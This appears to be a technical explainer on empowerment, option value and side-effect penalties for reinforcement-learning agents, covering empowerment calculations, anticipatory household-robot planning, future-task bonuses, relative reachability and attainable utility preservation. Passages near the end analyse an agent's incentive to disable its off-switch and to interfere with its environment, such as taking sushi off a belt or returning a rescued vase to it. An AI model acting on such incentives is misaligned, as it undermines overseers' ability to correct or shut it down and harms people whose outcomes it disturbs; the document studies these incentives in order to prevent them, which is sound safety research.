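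If moves never fail, we can calculate empowerment by counting states. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the end state minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the sequence of moves. Here the sequence determines the end state, so no uncertainty remains. The uncertainty about the end state is greatest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each state it can reach. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in exactly n steps, where two sequences that lead to the same state count once.

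| Place on the three-goal map | End states after one step | One-step empowerment | End states after two steps | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Hub | 4 | 2 bits | 4 | 2 bits |
| Any goal | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises one-step empowerment goes to the hub. One that maximises two-step empowerment stays at the start, because it can reach all five places from there but couldn't return to the start from the hub. If the agent learns its goal after its first move, staying is worth 0.756 and going to the hub is worth 0.81, so the longer horizon leads to the worse choice. Both agents avoid entering a goal too early.

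### When one more bit doubles the chance of success

Under the right conditions, empowerment is an exact guide to where an agent should be when it learns its goal. Suppose that

- the world has N states, and each is equally likely to be the goal
- moves never fail
- the agent learns its goal in state s with exactly n steps left, and succeeds if it is at the goal when time runs out.

The agent then succeeds whenever its goal is one of the states it can reach in n steps. There are 2 to the power of its n-step empowerment E of these, so

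chance of success = 2ᴱ / N.

Each additional bit of empowerment doubles the chance of success, so the best place to be when the goal is disclosed is the one with the highest empowerment. The three-goal map would meet these conditions only if the start and the hub were also possible goals and each of the five places had a probability of one in five. With one step left, the agent would then succeed 80% of the time from the hub and 60% from the start. With two steps left, it would succeed 80% of the time from the hub and always from the start. Empowerment ranks the two places correctly in both cases.

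An agent can use the formula to rank places by their empowerment, but average empowerment can misrank gambles between places. Suppose one move leads for certain to a place with four reachable end states, and another leads with equal probability to a place with one or a place with nine. Average empowerment is 2 bits for the safe move and about 1.58 bits for the gamble. But the average number of reachable states is four for the safe move and five for the gamble, so the agent should gamble. It should average the number of reachable states, 2ᴱ, instead of the empowerment E, because the logarithm in E undervalues large sets of options.

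Once the agent knows its goal, it has to stop maximising empowerment. Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment-maximising algorithm won't seek out a goal that lies in a state with low empowerment. Every goal on the three-goal map has an empowerment of zero, so an agent that maximised only empowerment would stay outside all of them, even after learning which one to enter. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a hiker who stays on a mountain peak, from which many trails lead down, with one who walks down a trail. An agent that learns its goal late needs to act like the first hiker until it learns the goal, and then like the second.

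So empowerment can at most stand in for the agent's policy before disclosure. If disclosure never comes, it can't do even that, because the agent should guess at once, whereas one that maximises empowerment would wait forever and earn nothing.

### Central places

The best-known argument for using empowerment when the goal is unknown comes from Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. They claim that maximising empowerment takes an agent approximately to the place with the smallest expected distance to a randomly chosen goal, which in network terms has high *closeness centrality*. They compare the agent with a goalkeeper who stands midway between the posts for a penalty kick. They call this place "the best guess" for an agent with an unknown goal, provided that the agent wants to minimise its number of steps.

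The evidence is a series of correlations. In a maze of 100 cells, cells with higher five-step empowerment tend to have a shorter average distance to the other cells. Empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so an agent can reach between 11 and 46 cells in five steps, depending on where it starts. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) found a similar correlation in a world with a pushable box and in random networks. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody had worked out in general when the relationship holds, and that one can construct counterexamples.

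A short calculation explains both the correlations and the counterexamples. Let Eₙ be the n-step empowerment of a place, and suppose again that moves are certain and that all N states are equally likely to be the goal. If the agent can also wait wherever it likes, the chance that its goal is within n steps is 2 to the power Eₙ, divided by N. The expected number of steps to the goal is the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the chance that the goal is more than n steps away:

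expected steps = (1 − 2^E₀ / N) + (1 − 2^E₁ / N) + (1 − 2^E₂ / N) + …

Average distance therefore depends on empowerment at every horizon. If one place has at least as much empowerment as another at every horizon, it is at least as close to the goal on average. If one place has more empowerment at short horizons and the other has more at long ones, choosing by empowerment at a single horizon may lead to the place that is farther from the goal on average.

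Suppose an agent with six equally likely goals can wait at a farm or in a village. From the farm, five goals are two steps away and the sixth is twenty. From the village, four goals are one step away and two are three. The agent can reach five goals within two steps from the farm and four from the village, but the average distance to a goal is five steps from the farm and 1.7 from the village. Counting the goals within two steps ignores the difference between a goal three steps away and one twenty steps away.

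Empowerment can fail to distinguish between positions when the horizon is very short or very long. Salge and colleagues point out that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a cell with walls just one step away has the same empowerment as one in an open field. With a horizon long enough to reach the whole maze from anywhere, every cell scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer the middle to a corner. Empowerment can also miss something important just beyond the horizon. Jung and colleagues calculate three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi and find that it rises within two steps of a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gives the taxi new ways to affect the world. Further away, the passenger doesn't affect the taxi's empowerment, even though an agent whose goal might involve that passenger would have reason to stay nearby.

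Centrality is also useful only when the agent can eventually reach every possible goal, which it can't on a map with dead ends. On the original three-goal map, an agent can never get from the hub back to the start, so the expected distance from the hub to a randomly chosen place is infinite.

Ji and colleagues prove that empowered states are central in a more abstract sense, which also covers noisy worlds. They define the agent's future state as the one it occupies when a random clock stops, which happens at each step with probability 1 − γ. Each policy available from the current state produces a probability distribution over that future state. The centre is the distribution over future states that makes the greatest divergence from it to any of these achievable distributions as small as possible. That greatest divergence equals the agent's empowerment, so high empowerment means that the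 agent can choose between very different futures. Because the centre is a distribution, being central in this sense doesn't guarantee a short average trip to a goal.

One of their experiments shows how keeping goals reachable can differ from maximising empowerment. An agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top lets it enter areas that are otherwise closed. An agent trained to maximise empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the room. If the goal is equally likely to be in any area, the key may well be worth fetching. But if all possible goals are in the open part of the room, the agent would do better to go straight to the middle.

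### Discounting

An agent that discounts future rewards values a reachable goal less the further away it is. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, and the agent can wait for its instructions at a station or on a square. It can reach five goals from the station, each in two steps, and four from the square, each in one step. If we count only the goals within two steps, the station scores higher, with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits against log₂ 4 = 2 bits for the square.

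The discounted chance of success is 0.5γ² at the station and 0.4γ on the square, so the fifth goal justifies the longer trip only if γ is above 0.8, meaning that the risk of being cut off is below one in five per step. With γ at 0.9, the station is worth 0.405 and the square 0.36, so the count gives the right answer. With γ at 0.7, the station is worth 0.245 and the square 0.28, so the agent should wait on the square.

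The version of empowerment that Ji and colleagues use includes γ but still gives a different answer. They show that a choice between K separate targets one step away is worth γ log K. By the same reasoning, a choice between K targets at the end of a two-step path is worth γ² log K. An agent maximising this quantity would prefer the square whenever γ was below 0.86. With γ at 0.85, it would wait on the square, although the station gives it a better discounted chance of success (0.361 against 0.34). The logarithm causes the difference, because a fifth goal raises the chance of success by 25% but the number of bits by only 16%.

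If all goals are equally likely and each move has a certain outcome, the agent can correct this by undoing the logarithm in empowerment and averaging over all horizons, with less weight on longer ones. This gives its discounted chance of success, (1 − γ) times the sum over n of γⁿ × 2^(Eₙ) / N.

### Outcomes that matter more than others

Empowerment does not depend on how likely each goal is. On the three-goal map, an agent that is 95% sure of goal 1 should go there directly, which is worth 0.855, compared with 0.81 for going to the hub. Maximising one-step empowerment would still take it to the hub, just as when the goals are equally likely.

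If an agent with no idea of its goal treated every end state as equally likely, the counting formula would apply. But the number of end states depends on how finely we divide up the world, so ignorance of the goal may not justify treating them that way. If goal 3 were a room with four corners that the agent could tell apart and reach directly from the hub, the number of end states at the hub would rise from four to seven, but an agent that only had to get into the room would be no better off. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in a world with a pushable box. The agent's empowerment is higher near the box if it can perceive the box and the same everywhere if it can't, although its actions have the same effects in both cases.

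Ji and colleagues work out how much reward empowerment guarantees when an agent learns its reward function late. The agent has a set of skills, and once it learns the reward of every state, it picks the skill with the best expected reward. If the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the agent's average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information that the choice of skill carries about the future state. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that empowered agents are ready for unknown tasks. However, the result is only a lower bound, so a place with more empowerment has a higher guaranteed minimum but another place may still be better. In their examples, the bound also becomes looser as the number of targets grows.

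The guarantee weakens, and can disappear, if some states' rewards vary more than others' or if the rewards are correlated. For any number of reachable end states, Ji and colleagues construct a prior under which learning the rewards is worth nothing. One such prior gives all the reachable states the same unknown reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one, even though it can choose its end state precisely.

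In continuous spaces an agent can have unlimited empowerment over differences that hardly matter. A robot that could put a cup down at any of a million distinguishable points within a millimetre would have about 20 bits of empowerment. If nearby positions are worth nearly the same, the robot gains almost nothing by choosing between them, even after it learns what its owner wants.

### Noise

When moves can fail, we can no longer calculate empowerment by counting, and ranking places by empowerment can give a different order from ranking them by the chance of success. Ji and colleagues compare two junctions. At the reliable junction, the agent can choose between two targets and always hits the one it chooses. At the slippery junction, it can choose between three other targets. It hits the one it aims at 23 times in 30, and otherwise is equally likely to hit either of the other two.

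Suppose all five targets are equally likely to be the goal. From the reliable junction, the agent succeeds 40% of the time. From the slippery one, it succeeds 3/5 × 23/30 = 46% of the time, so it should wait there. But the reliable junction has an empowerment of 1 bit and the slippery one only 0.57. Putting 0.57 bits into the counting formula gives a 30% chance of success, far below the true 46%.

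Empowerment is low at the slippery junction because each end state could have come from any of the three choices. An agent with a goal only needs to reach the right end state, even if its choice can't be inferred from the result. It gains more from having a third target than it loses through the occasional slip.

Ji and colleagues also find the slippery junction better when they compare the two using random rewards at the targets. That result depends on how they scale the rewards, which vary more when there are more targets. If the rewards at all five targets had the same spread, the reliable junction would be slightly better, by 0.56 to 0.55. The slippery junction would again be better if it hit its target more than 78% of the time, which is only slightly above the rate in the example. So noise can make empowerment a bad guide for random rewards too, but in this example the two junctions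 are nearly tied when the spreads are equal.

### From attaining goals to empowerment

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a general account of how far empowerment and the ability to attain goals can differ. It studies a person's power rather than an artificial agent's. The person knows their goal and pursues it for a fixed number of steps, while a robot that doesn't know the goal influences what the person's actions do. An agent that has just learned its goal is in the same position as this person, so results about what the person can attain from a state also bear on which state an agent should be in when it learns its goal.

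The paper connects attainment to empowerment through *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. This differs from disclosure, in which the agent itself learns the goal. If a prisoner knows exactly what they want but can't act on it, disclosure has occurred, but goal revelation is zero because the prisoner's day looks the same whatever they want.

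If the possible goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them, four quantities always come in this order:

a floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to events ≤ empowerment.

Each inequality has a simple reason.

1. An observer can guess that the person's goal is whichever one they achieved. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. *Fano's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, turns this success rate into a minimum number of bits.
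2. The goal affects events only through the person's actions. Events therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the actions carry into them.
3. Empowerment is the most information that any behaviour could carry from actions into events, and the person's actual behaviour is one of the possibilities.

Leaving out discounting, let c be the person's average chance of success over N goals. Provided c is at least 1/N, the floor can be as high as

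c × log₂(cN) + (1 − c) × log₂(N(1 − c) / (N − 1)).

With four goals, this gives 2 bits if the person always succeeds, 0.21 if they succeed half the time, and 0 if they succeed a quarter of the time, the rate expected by chance. The exact floor also depends on ζ, the exponent in Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, and is highest when ζ is 1.

On the three-goal map, an agent that knows its goal and is at the hub with one step left always reaches that goal. The floor, goal revelation and the information from its actions are all log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, while its empowerment is 2 bits because staying put is a fourth option. An agent at the start with one step left can reach only goal 1, so the floor is zero. An observer can still learn 0.92 bits from its move, which shows whether its goal is goal 1, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits.

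The chain implies that a place from which an agent can reliably reach many equally likely goals must have high empowerment. In a place with no empowerment, the agent can't have a better chance of success than a random guess. Low empowerment is therefore a good reason to rule out a place, but high empowerment isn't a sufficient reason to choose one.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use an example to show how little use high empowerment can be. A person is in a hub surrounded by four rooms and wants to enter a particular one. The hub also has a board of seven switches, which are irrelevant to any possible goal. The robot decides whether the switches or the doors work, and the person has three steps.

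If the switches work and the doors don't, the person can flip any one of the seven switches or do nothing at each of the three steps. That allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment, but the person can't enter any room. If the doors work and the switches don't, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub. That allows only 13 courses of events, or about 3.7 bits, but the person can attain any goal with certainty.

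| What works | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Doors | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore disable the doors. Adding switches or steps would strengthen its preference for the board without limit.

These figures count whole sequences of events, whereas the definition from Klyubin and colleagues counts only end states, but the ranking is the same either way. After three steps, the person could have left the board in any of 64 patterns (6 bits). With the doors working, they could end up in the hub or one of four rooms (2.3 bits).

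The same problem arises for an agent that doesn't yet know its own goal. Suppose its first move takes it to either a room full of switches or a hub with working doors, and it then learns which of the four rooms it has to enter. Maximising empowerment leads it to the switch room, where it will certainly fail. The switch room would be the better choice if its goal might be any pattern of switches. The better choice therefore depends on the prior over goals, which empowerment doesn't depend on.

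Another example from the paper applies less directly to such an agent. A person has two possible goals and succeeds 90% of the time at whichever one they pursue. If someone rewires the controls so that pursuing each goal produces the other, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds if they keep using the controls as before. An agent that knew about the rewiring could use the opposite control and succeed as often as before, while one with an outdated model of its controls would fail as the person does.

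### Random environments

The toggle board is an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. From every state, a simulated person could take one of eight actions. Each action led to one of five outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities. All five outcomes were equally likely to be the person's goal. The environments lasted one step.

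Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments. The paper compares this with a coin flip, but two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. Even when the measures disagreed, they were usually close. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

The comparison with attainment matters more for an agent that doesn't know its goal. In these environments, the floor ranks states in exactly the same order as the average chance of success. The floor's rank correlation with empowerment (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.58, which means the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Empowerment is thus a useful but rough guide to the chance of success in these environments.

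The set-up is favourable to empowerment. With only one step, discounting and the horizon can't make the two rankings disagree. Irrelevant outcomes can't either, because every outcome is equally likely to be the goal. The only remaining source of disagreement is noise. If every action had a certain outcome, the counting formula would apply and the rankings would be identical. Accordingly, the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was higher in environments where actions had more predictable outcomes, at 0.81 instead of 0.75. It was lower in environments with more actions and outcomes.

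### What an agent with an unknown goal should maximise

An agent that is about to learn its goal should choose its position to maximise *prior-weighted attainment*,

the sum over goals g of p(g) × V(s, g),

where p(g) is the goal prior and V(s, g) is the discounted chance of attaining g from state s. POWER has the same structure, with reward functions in place of goals. If the agent can also earn something before disclosure, it has to weigh that against its position, as in the delayed specification game.

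This sum reduces to the counting formula when every end state has the same prior probability and V(s, g) is 1 for the states the agent can reach by a fixed deadline and 0 for the rest. Under those conditions, maximising empowerment is the same policy as keeping as many goals as possible reachable. Otherwise the agent may have to give up some empowerment to improve its chances of achieving its goal. Turner conjectures that a function of empowerment sets a lower bound on POWER, which would make empowerment relevant beyond these conditions, but he doesn't prove it.

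A designer could try to repair empowerment by restricting what the agent senses. Salge and colleagues suggest calculating it from only part of the sensor input to focus an agent on something such as its own location. On the toggle board, a sensor that registered only which room the person had entered would reduce the empowerment of the switches from 9 bits to zero, and a robot that maximised empowerment would then leave the doors working. But the designer must already know which outcomes could be goals in order to choose that sensor. A designer who knows this and has a rough probability for each goal could have the agent maximise its chance of success directly.

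## When one task follows another

A household robot usually knows its current task but not what people will ask of it next. The current task gives it reason to take the shortest path, but because other tasks may follow, it should also care where that path ends.

### What one task leaves for the next

Suppose the next task begins as soon as the agent finishes the present one. If the agent finishes after n steps in state x, its expected return over both tasks is

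γⁿ + γⁿ × A(x),

where A(x) is the prior-weighted attainment of x, the sum over possible next goals g′ of p(g′) × V(x, g′). The agent earns γⁿ on the present task, and γⁿ × A(x) is the discounted value of the state in which the next task finds it.

This sum favours a longer route only if the agent can affect x. In Kaelbling's grid, the goal jumps to a random place as soon as the agent reaches it, so the agent is always standing on the old goal when the new one appears. Since x is the same whichever route the agent takes, it should still take the shortest path. The agent can affect x if several states complete the task, as when a robot can leave a parcel on any shelf, or if its route changes something else, such as a vase in the way.

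To give the agent a choice on the three-goal map, suppose goal 1 is a room with two ends, and reaching either end completes the task. The direct move from the start leads to the near end, which has no exit. The move from the hub leads to the far end, from which the agent can return to the hub. The agent's current goal is goal 1, and its next will be goal 2 or goal 3 with equal probability.

| Route to goal 1 | Return on the present task | Discounted value of the next task | Total |
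|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Through the hub | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.47 |

The agent should go through the hub, because it loses 0.09 on the present task but gains 0.66 on the next. The detour is worthwhile as long as the chance of another task is above about 14%.

If the designer stops counting rewards when the present task ends, the agent's return no longer includes the value of the next task, and the direct move becomes better, by 0.90 to 0.81. This is true whatever the agent believes about the future. Even if it were certain that goal 2 comes next, its best policy would still be to shut itself in at the near end.

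Returning the agent to the start between tasks leads to the same choice for a different reason. The next task still adds to the agent's return, but it is worth 0.81 wherever the agent finished the last one, so the agent can gain only by starting it sooner. The direct move is then worth 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.81, or 1.63, against 1.47 for the route through the hub. An agent therefore has reason to protect its later options only if its return includes later tasks and each task begins where the last one ended.

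### Robots that plan for the next request

Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, apply this kind of two-part sum to a simulated household robot that receives its tasks one at a time. They use costs instead of rewards. Among all the end states x that complete the present task, the robot looks for the one that minimises

cost of reaching x + the sum over possible next tasks of P(task) × cost of that task from x.

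For example, a robot clearing the dining table could put a dirty plate on a nearby desk. Carrying it to the sink takes longer now, but keeps the desk free and saves work if the next request is to wash the plate.

An ordinary planning program can compute the cost of reaching x. The expected cost of the next task takes too long to compute on the spot, so Dhakal and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from examples they had solved in advance. In a simple world of blocks and coloured regions, with 20 to 25 possible tasks, the robot's total cost was 5% lower than with a planner that considers only the present task. They also tested *preparation*, in which the robot can rearrange things before it has any task, looking for the state with the lowest expected cost for whatever task comes first. This lowered costs by 11%.

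*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) extended the method to simulated homes with up to 14 rooms and to a restaurant. The table gives the average cost per task over 500 sequences, with 20 tasks per sequence in the homes and 40 in the restaurant. The percentages are savings compared with the top row.

| What the robot considers | Homes | Restaurant |
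|---|---|---|
| Present task only | 260.1 | 1,139.1 |
| Present and next task | 246.1 (5.4%) | 780.6 (31.5%) |
| Present task only, after preparation | 155.7 (40.1%) | 727.9 (36.1%) |
| Present and next task, after preparation | 154.5 (40.6%) | 654.7 (42.5%) |

Looking ahead saved much less in the homes than in the restaurant, probably because the robot had little choice about how its tasks ended. Every task in the homes was to put a particular object in a particular place. In the restaurant, a robot serving fruit can also wash the knife, or drop a dirty bowl in the sink on its way.

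A robot that looks only one task ahead also undervalues lasting improvements. Suppose tidying a cupboard takes 5 units of effort and saves 2 on each of the next ten tasks. The robot compares 5 with 2 and leaves the cupboard as it is, although tidying would save 15 overall. This may partly explain why preparation helped so much more than looking ahead did in the homes.

The comparison also favors preparation because the robot searches for the best state without counting the cost of reaching it. Over 20 home tasks, preparation saves a robot that considers only the present task about 2,090 units, roughly the cost of eight tasks in an unprepared home. Preparing would therefore be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

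Both sets of results come from simulations, and both methods start from a known list of tasks with known probabilities, at least during training. Someone who buys a robot may not be able to supply such a list.

### Empowerment with a goal attached

A designer who can't say which tasks will follow might use empowerment in place of A(x). Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, propose a version of empowerment for agents that already have a goal. Ordinary empowerment allows every way of choosing an action sequence at random. Catenacci Volpi and Polani allow only those that are good enough for the present goal:

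goal-directed empowerment(s) = the maximum of I(A; S′), provided that the average value of A for the present goal is at least Q̄.

As before, A is the action sequence and S′ is the end state. Q̄ is the lowest average value the designer will accept. The value of a sequence includes the return from acting optimally for the goal afterwards.

Suppose an agent with goal 1 is at the start of the original three-goal map and looks one step ahead. The direct move is worth 0.90, and going to the hub or staying put is worth 0.81. With no requirement on the value of its moves, the agent has the full 1.58 bits of empowerment. If its moves have to be worth 0.87 on average, it must choose the direct move two times in three, which leaves it with 1.25 bits. If they have to average 0.90, it must always choose the direct move and has no empowerment left.

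Catenacci Volpi and Polani use one trade-off parameter, μ, for all states instead of setting Q̄ separately for each. The agent chooses the move that leads to the best combination of information and μ times the value for its goal. When μ is 0, it ignores the goal and maximises ordinary empowerment. When μ is very large, it follows the optimal policy for the goal. In a grid of 81 cells, agents averaged 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment with μ at 0, and almost none when μ was high enough to make them optimal.

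In between, the agent can get stuck. In one grid, the shortest path to the goal leads through a narrow tunnel, where the agent has few options, and the way around is much longer. The agent loses 1 point for each step before it arrives. With μ at 0.03, it walks to the tunnel entrance and stops. With μ at 0.04, it stops one cell inside. With μ at 0.17, it goes through to the goal.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stop as the behaviour of an agent that half expects a new goal and stays where it could pursue either one. But an agent with that belief would have to consider how likely the change was and how soon it would come, because it loses a point for every step it waits. μ includes neither estimate. An agent with μ at 0.03 stops at the tunnel and stays there indefinitely, even if its goal will never change. Catenacci Volpi and Polani say that their method is not meant to solve problems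 with uncertain goals optimally.

One experiment tested whether empowered routes help when the goal changes. In a larger grid, the optimal agent took the tunnel and the empowered agent took a longer route around it. After 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps, the goal moved to a random place, and each agent applied its own method to the new goal. Over 10,000 simulations, the empowered agent did no worse than the optimal one after the move, and perhaps slightly better.

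Catenacci Volpi and Polani counted returns only from the moment the goal changed, so their results leave out the points lost on the detour. This omission doesn't matter when the goal changes while both agents are still on the way, because each has lost 1 point per step on either route. But the longer route loses more points when the goal stays where it is, and the test included no such trials, so we can't tell from the results how likely a change must be to justify the detour. The empowered agent also kept using its less direct method after the change, which may have hidden some of the benefit of its position. A fairer comparison would have let both agents take the shortest path to the new goal.

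In another experiment, the agent could finish at either of two goals. The way to one led through cells that deducted 1.5 points instead of 1, and the way to the other led through cells where the agent often slipped sideways. With μ at 6.7, the agent accepted the larger deduction to avoid slipping, and with μ at 10.2, it risked the slippery cells. In both cases, it first walked up the middle of the grid and chose between the goals only when it had to.

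A late choice is option-preserving in the strict sense only if the agent gives something up by making it. With μ at 10.2, the agent behaved in the same way as the optimal policy, so it gave up nothing by choosing late, even though it looked as if it was keeping its options open. It also had nothing to learn about its goal, since either one would do.

### Rewards for leaving the world usable

Designers of AI systems have another reason to care about the state in which a task ends. A robot carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase because nobody thought to mention the vase in its reward function. Researchers call such changes *side effects* if the task didn't require them. The designer can't list every possible side effect. But many side effects make some later task harder, so a general reward for leaving later tasks achievable might prevent those.

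Krakovna and colleagues build this reward directly. At each step, their agent receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus,

β × D × the sum over future goals g′ of p(g′) × V(s, g′).

The sum is again prior-weighted attainment, with every state equally likely to be the next goal. The designer chooses β, the importance of future tasks. D is 1 if the current task has just ended. Otherwise, D is 1 − γ, the chance that the task breaks off at that step. *Be Considerate* (2021) examines the case where γ is 1. The current task then never breaks off, so the agent receives the bonus only for the state in which the task ends, as on the map with the two-ended room.

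An older method rewards the agent only for being able to return to its starting state. This works as long as the task changes nothing permanently. But a cook who has to break eggs for an omelette can't return to a kitchen with whole eggs, and after that the method treats burning the kitchen down as no worse than breaking the eggs. A bonus that covers many future goals still treats burning the kitchen down as worse.

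Krakovna and colleagues compared the methods in *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of square cells. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it, and the agent doesn't need to touch it. In the others, taking the shortest path to the goal means going through a vase or pushing boxes into corners, where nobody can get them out. The table gives the average number of times per run that the agent disturbed the sushi or caused a side effect.

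| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes and two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These agents calculated the value of future tasks exactly, which is possible only in very small worlds. In a world with three boxes and three coins, the computer ran out of memory. An agent that instead estimated the values with a neural network caused about one side effect per run in that world, compared with three for an agent without any bonus.

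### The incentive to interfere

The agent with the simple future-task bonus takes the sushi off the belt so that later tasks that need it remain possible. Krakovna and colleagues work out when this kind of interference happens in a world with two states, pictured here as a whole candle and a burnt one. The candle burns down unless the agent blows it out. A whole candle can still become a burnt one later, but not the reverse. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent gets a larger bonus by blowing the candle out unless a future task is more than ten times as likely to need the burnt candle as the whole one.

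To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with a *baseline*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. They imagine a second agent that has followed the baseline from the start, and give both agents the same future task. The real agent receives its reward only when both have reached the goal. If moves never fail, its value for each future goal is the lower of the two agents' values. In the candle example, the imagined agent has only a burnt candle, so the real agent gets no credit for tasks that need a whole one. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in every world where moves never fail, following the baseline earns the largest possible bonus.

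*Relative reachability*, the method from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), gives the agent the same incentives in such worlds. The reachability of a state is V(s, g) with that state as the goal g. The method penalizes the agent for each state that it has made harder to reach than it would be under the baseline.

The agent's incentives depend on when the comparison with the baseline starts. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline starts at the beginning of the task, the door was never opened in the baseline and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. If the comparison restarts at every step, then once the door is open, doing nothing means leaving it open. The vase now breaks in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to prevent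 it.

Starting from the beginning can cause the opposite problem. An agent told to save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt might collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken by default. Krakovna and colleagues prefer to start from the beginning and write the task reward so that the vase has to stay safe.

A baseline also has a drawback that these gridworlds don't show. An agent that will really have to do the next task may need the sushi, so taking it is not a mistake for that agent. The baseline protects other people by making the agent ignore some of its own option value, but it also makes the agent ignore the benefits of preparation. A household robot that moves a dirty plate to the sink makes the plate easier to wash than it would have been by default, but the baseline rule gives the robot no credit for this. Most of the savings in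 the simulated homes came from this kind of preparation.

Penalising a loss of empowerment would not solve the problem of side effects either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could break a vase and gain some other option. The agent's empowerment might then stay the same, so it would receive no penalty for breaking the vase.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the possibility that the designer has given the agent the wrong reward function and will correct it later. The agent should then do its present task without losing the ability to do the right one. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* or AUP, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could do on each auxiliary function after that action and after doing nothing.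 Its reward is

task reward − λ × (the total change in these values, up or down) / (their total after doing nothing),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The auxiliary functions needn't resemble the right reward function. In a gridworld where the agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, five random functions were enough to make it do so. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others; a broken machine, for example, hinders almost everything a factory might make.

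Turner and colleagues penalise the agent for becoming more capable because a penalty for losses alone would leave it free to disable its off-switch. If the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch, doing so greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. However, AUP would also penalise the household robot for preparation, whereas the baseline rule merely gives it no credit.

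Even AUP can fail to deter an agent from disabling its off-switch if it compares only one step ahead. Suppose the agent can disable the switch now or at the next step, and the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the penalty is based on a difference of 1 instead of 250. Turner and colleagues avoid this by having the agent simulate doing nothing for several more steps before it compares the values.

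How an agent models the end of its task can also distort the penalty. In these gridworlds, the run ends when the agent reaches its goal. It can then achieve none of the auxiliary functions, so finishing the task incurs the largest possible loss. If λ is above 1, the penalty exceeds the reward of 1 for finishing, so the agent never finishes. An agent with the future-task bonus doesn't have this problem, because in its model the next task begins where the current one ends.

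### How much weight later goals deserve

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* derives a weight that plays the part of λ. The paper rewrites its rule for a constant chance p of disclosure as a reward with a penalty. Before disclosure, the agent should act as if its reward in each state s were

mean reward of s − p/(1 − p) × (mean optimal value after doing nothing since the beginning − mean optimal value of s).

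The weight p/(1 − p), which also appears in the earlier form of the rule, is the odds of disclosure at a given step, and it tends to 0 as p does. The agent should therefore be less careful when correction is further off, because in this model care is useful only once the agent learns its true goal. The limit agrees with the result that an agent that will never learn its goal should maximise its mean reward.

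This formula resembles a side-effect penalty, but subtracting its baseline doesn't affect which policy is best. The baseline is the value of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, and the agent can't change that. An agent following the formula would still have a reason to take the sushi. The formula also credits gains in value, whereas AUP penalises them. The paper acknowledges that it hasn't derived any existing method from the game, and that choosing a baseline remains more an art than a science.

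The paper tests whether AUP helps an agent that learns its goal late. In the experiment, an AUP agent and an ordinary one each acted for ten steps in a gridworld, then learned the true reward function and acted optimally for it. The researchers scored both agents on 1,000 random reward functions that neither had seen, counting rewards earned before and after the agents learned the true function. With a discount factor γ of 0.996, a reward of 1 at every step forever would be worth 250.

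| Gridworld | Reward functions on which AUP scored higher | Mean advantage | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate that the agent can push into a corner | 78% | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Person whom the agent can bump into | 49% | 1.22 | −0.03 |

With the crate, AUP left the agent better placed for most goals. With the person, it did no better than the ordinary agent on a typical goal, and its small average advantage came from a minority of goals on which it did much better. The researchers could not explain the difference. The test also favoured AUP, because they drew the agent's auxiliary functions from the same distribution as the reward functions used to score it.

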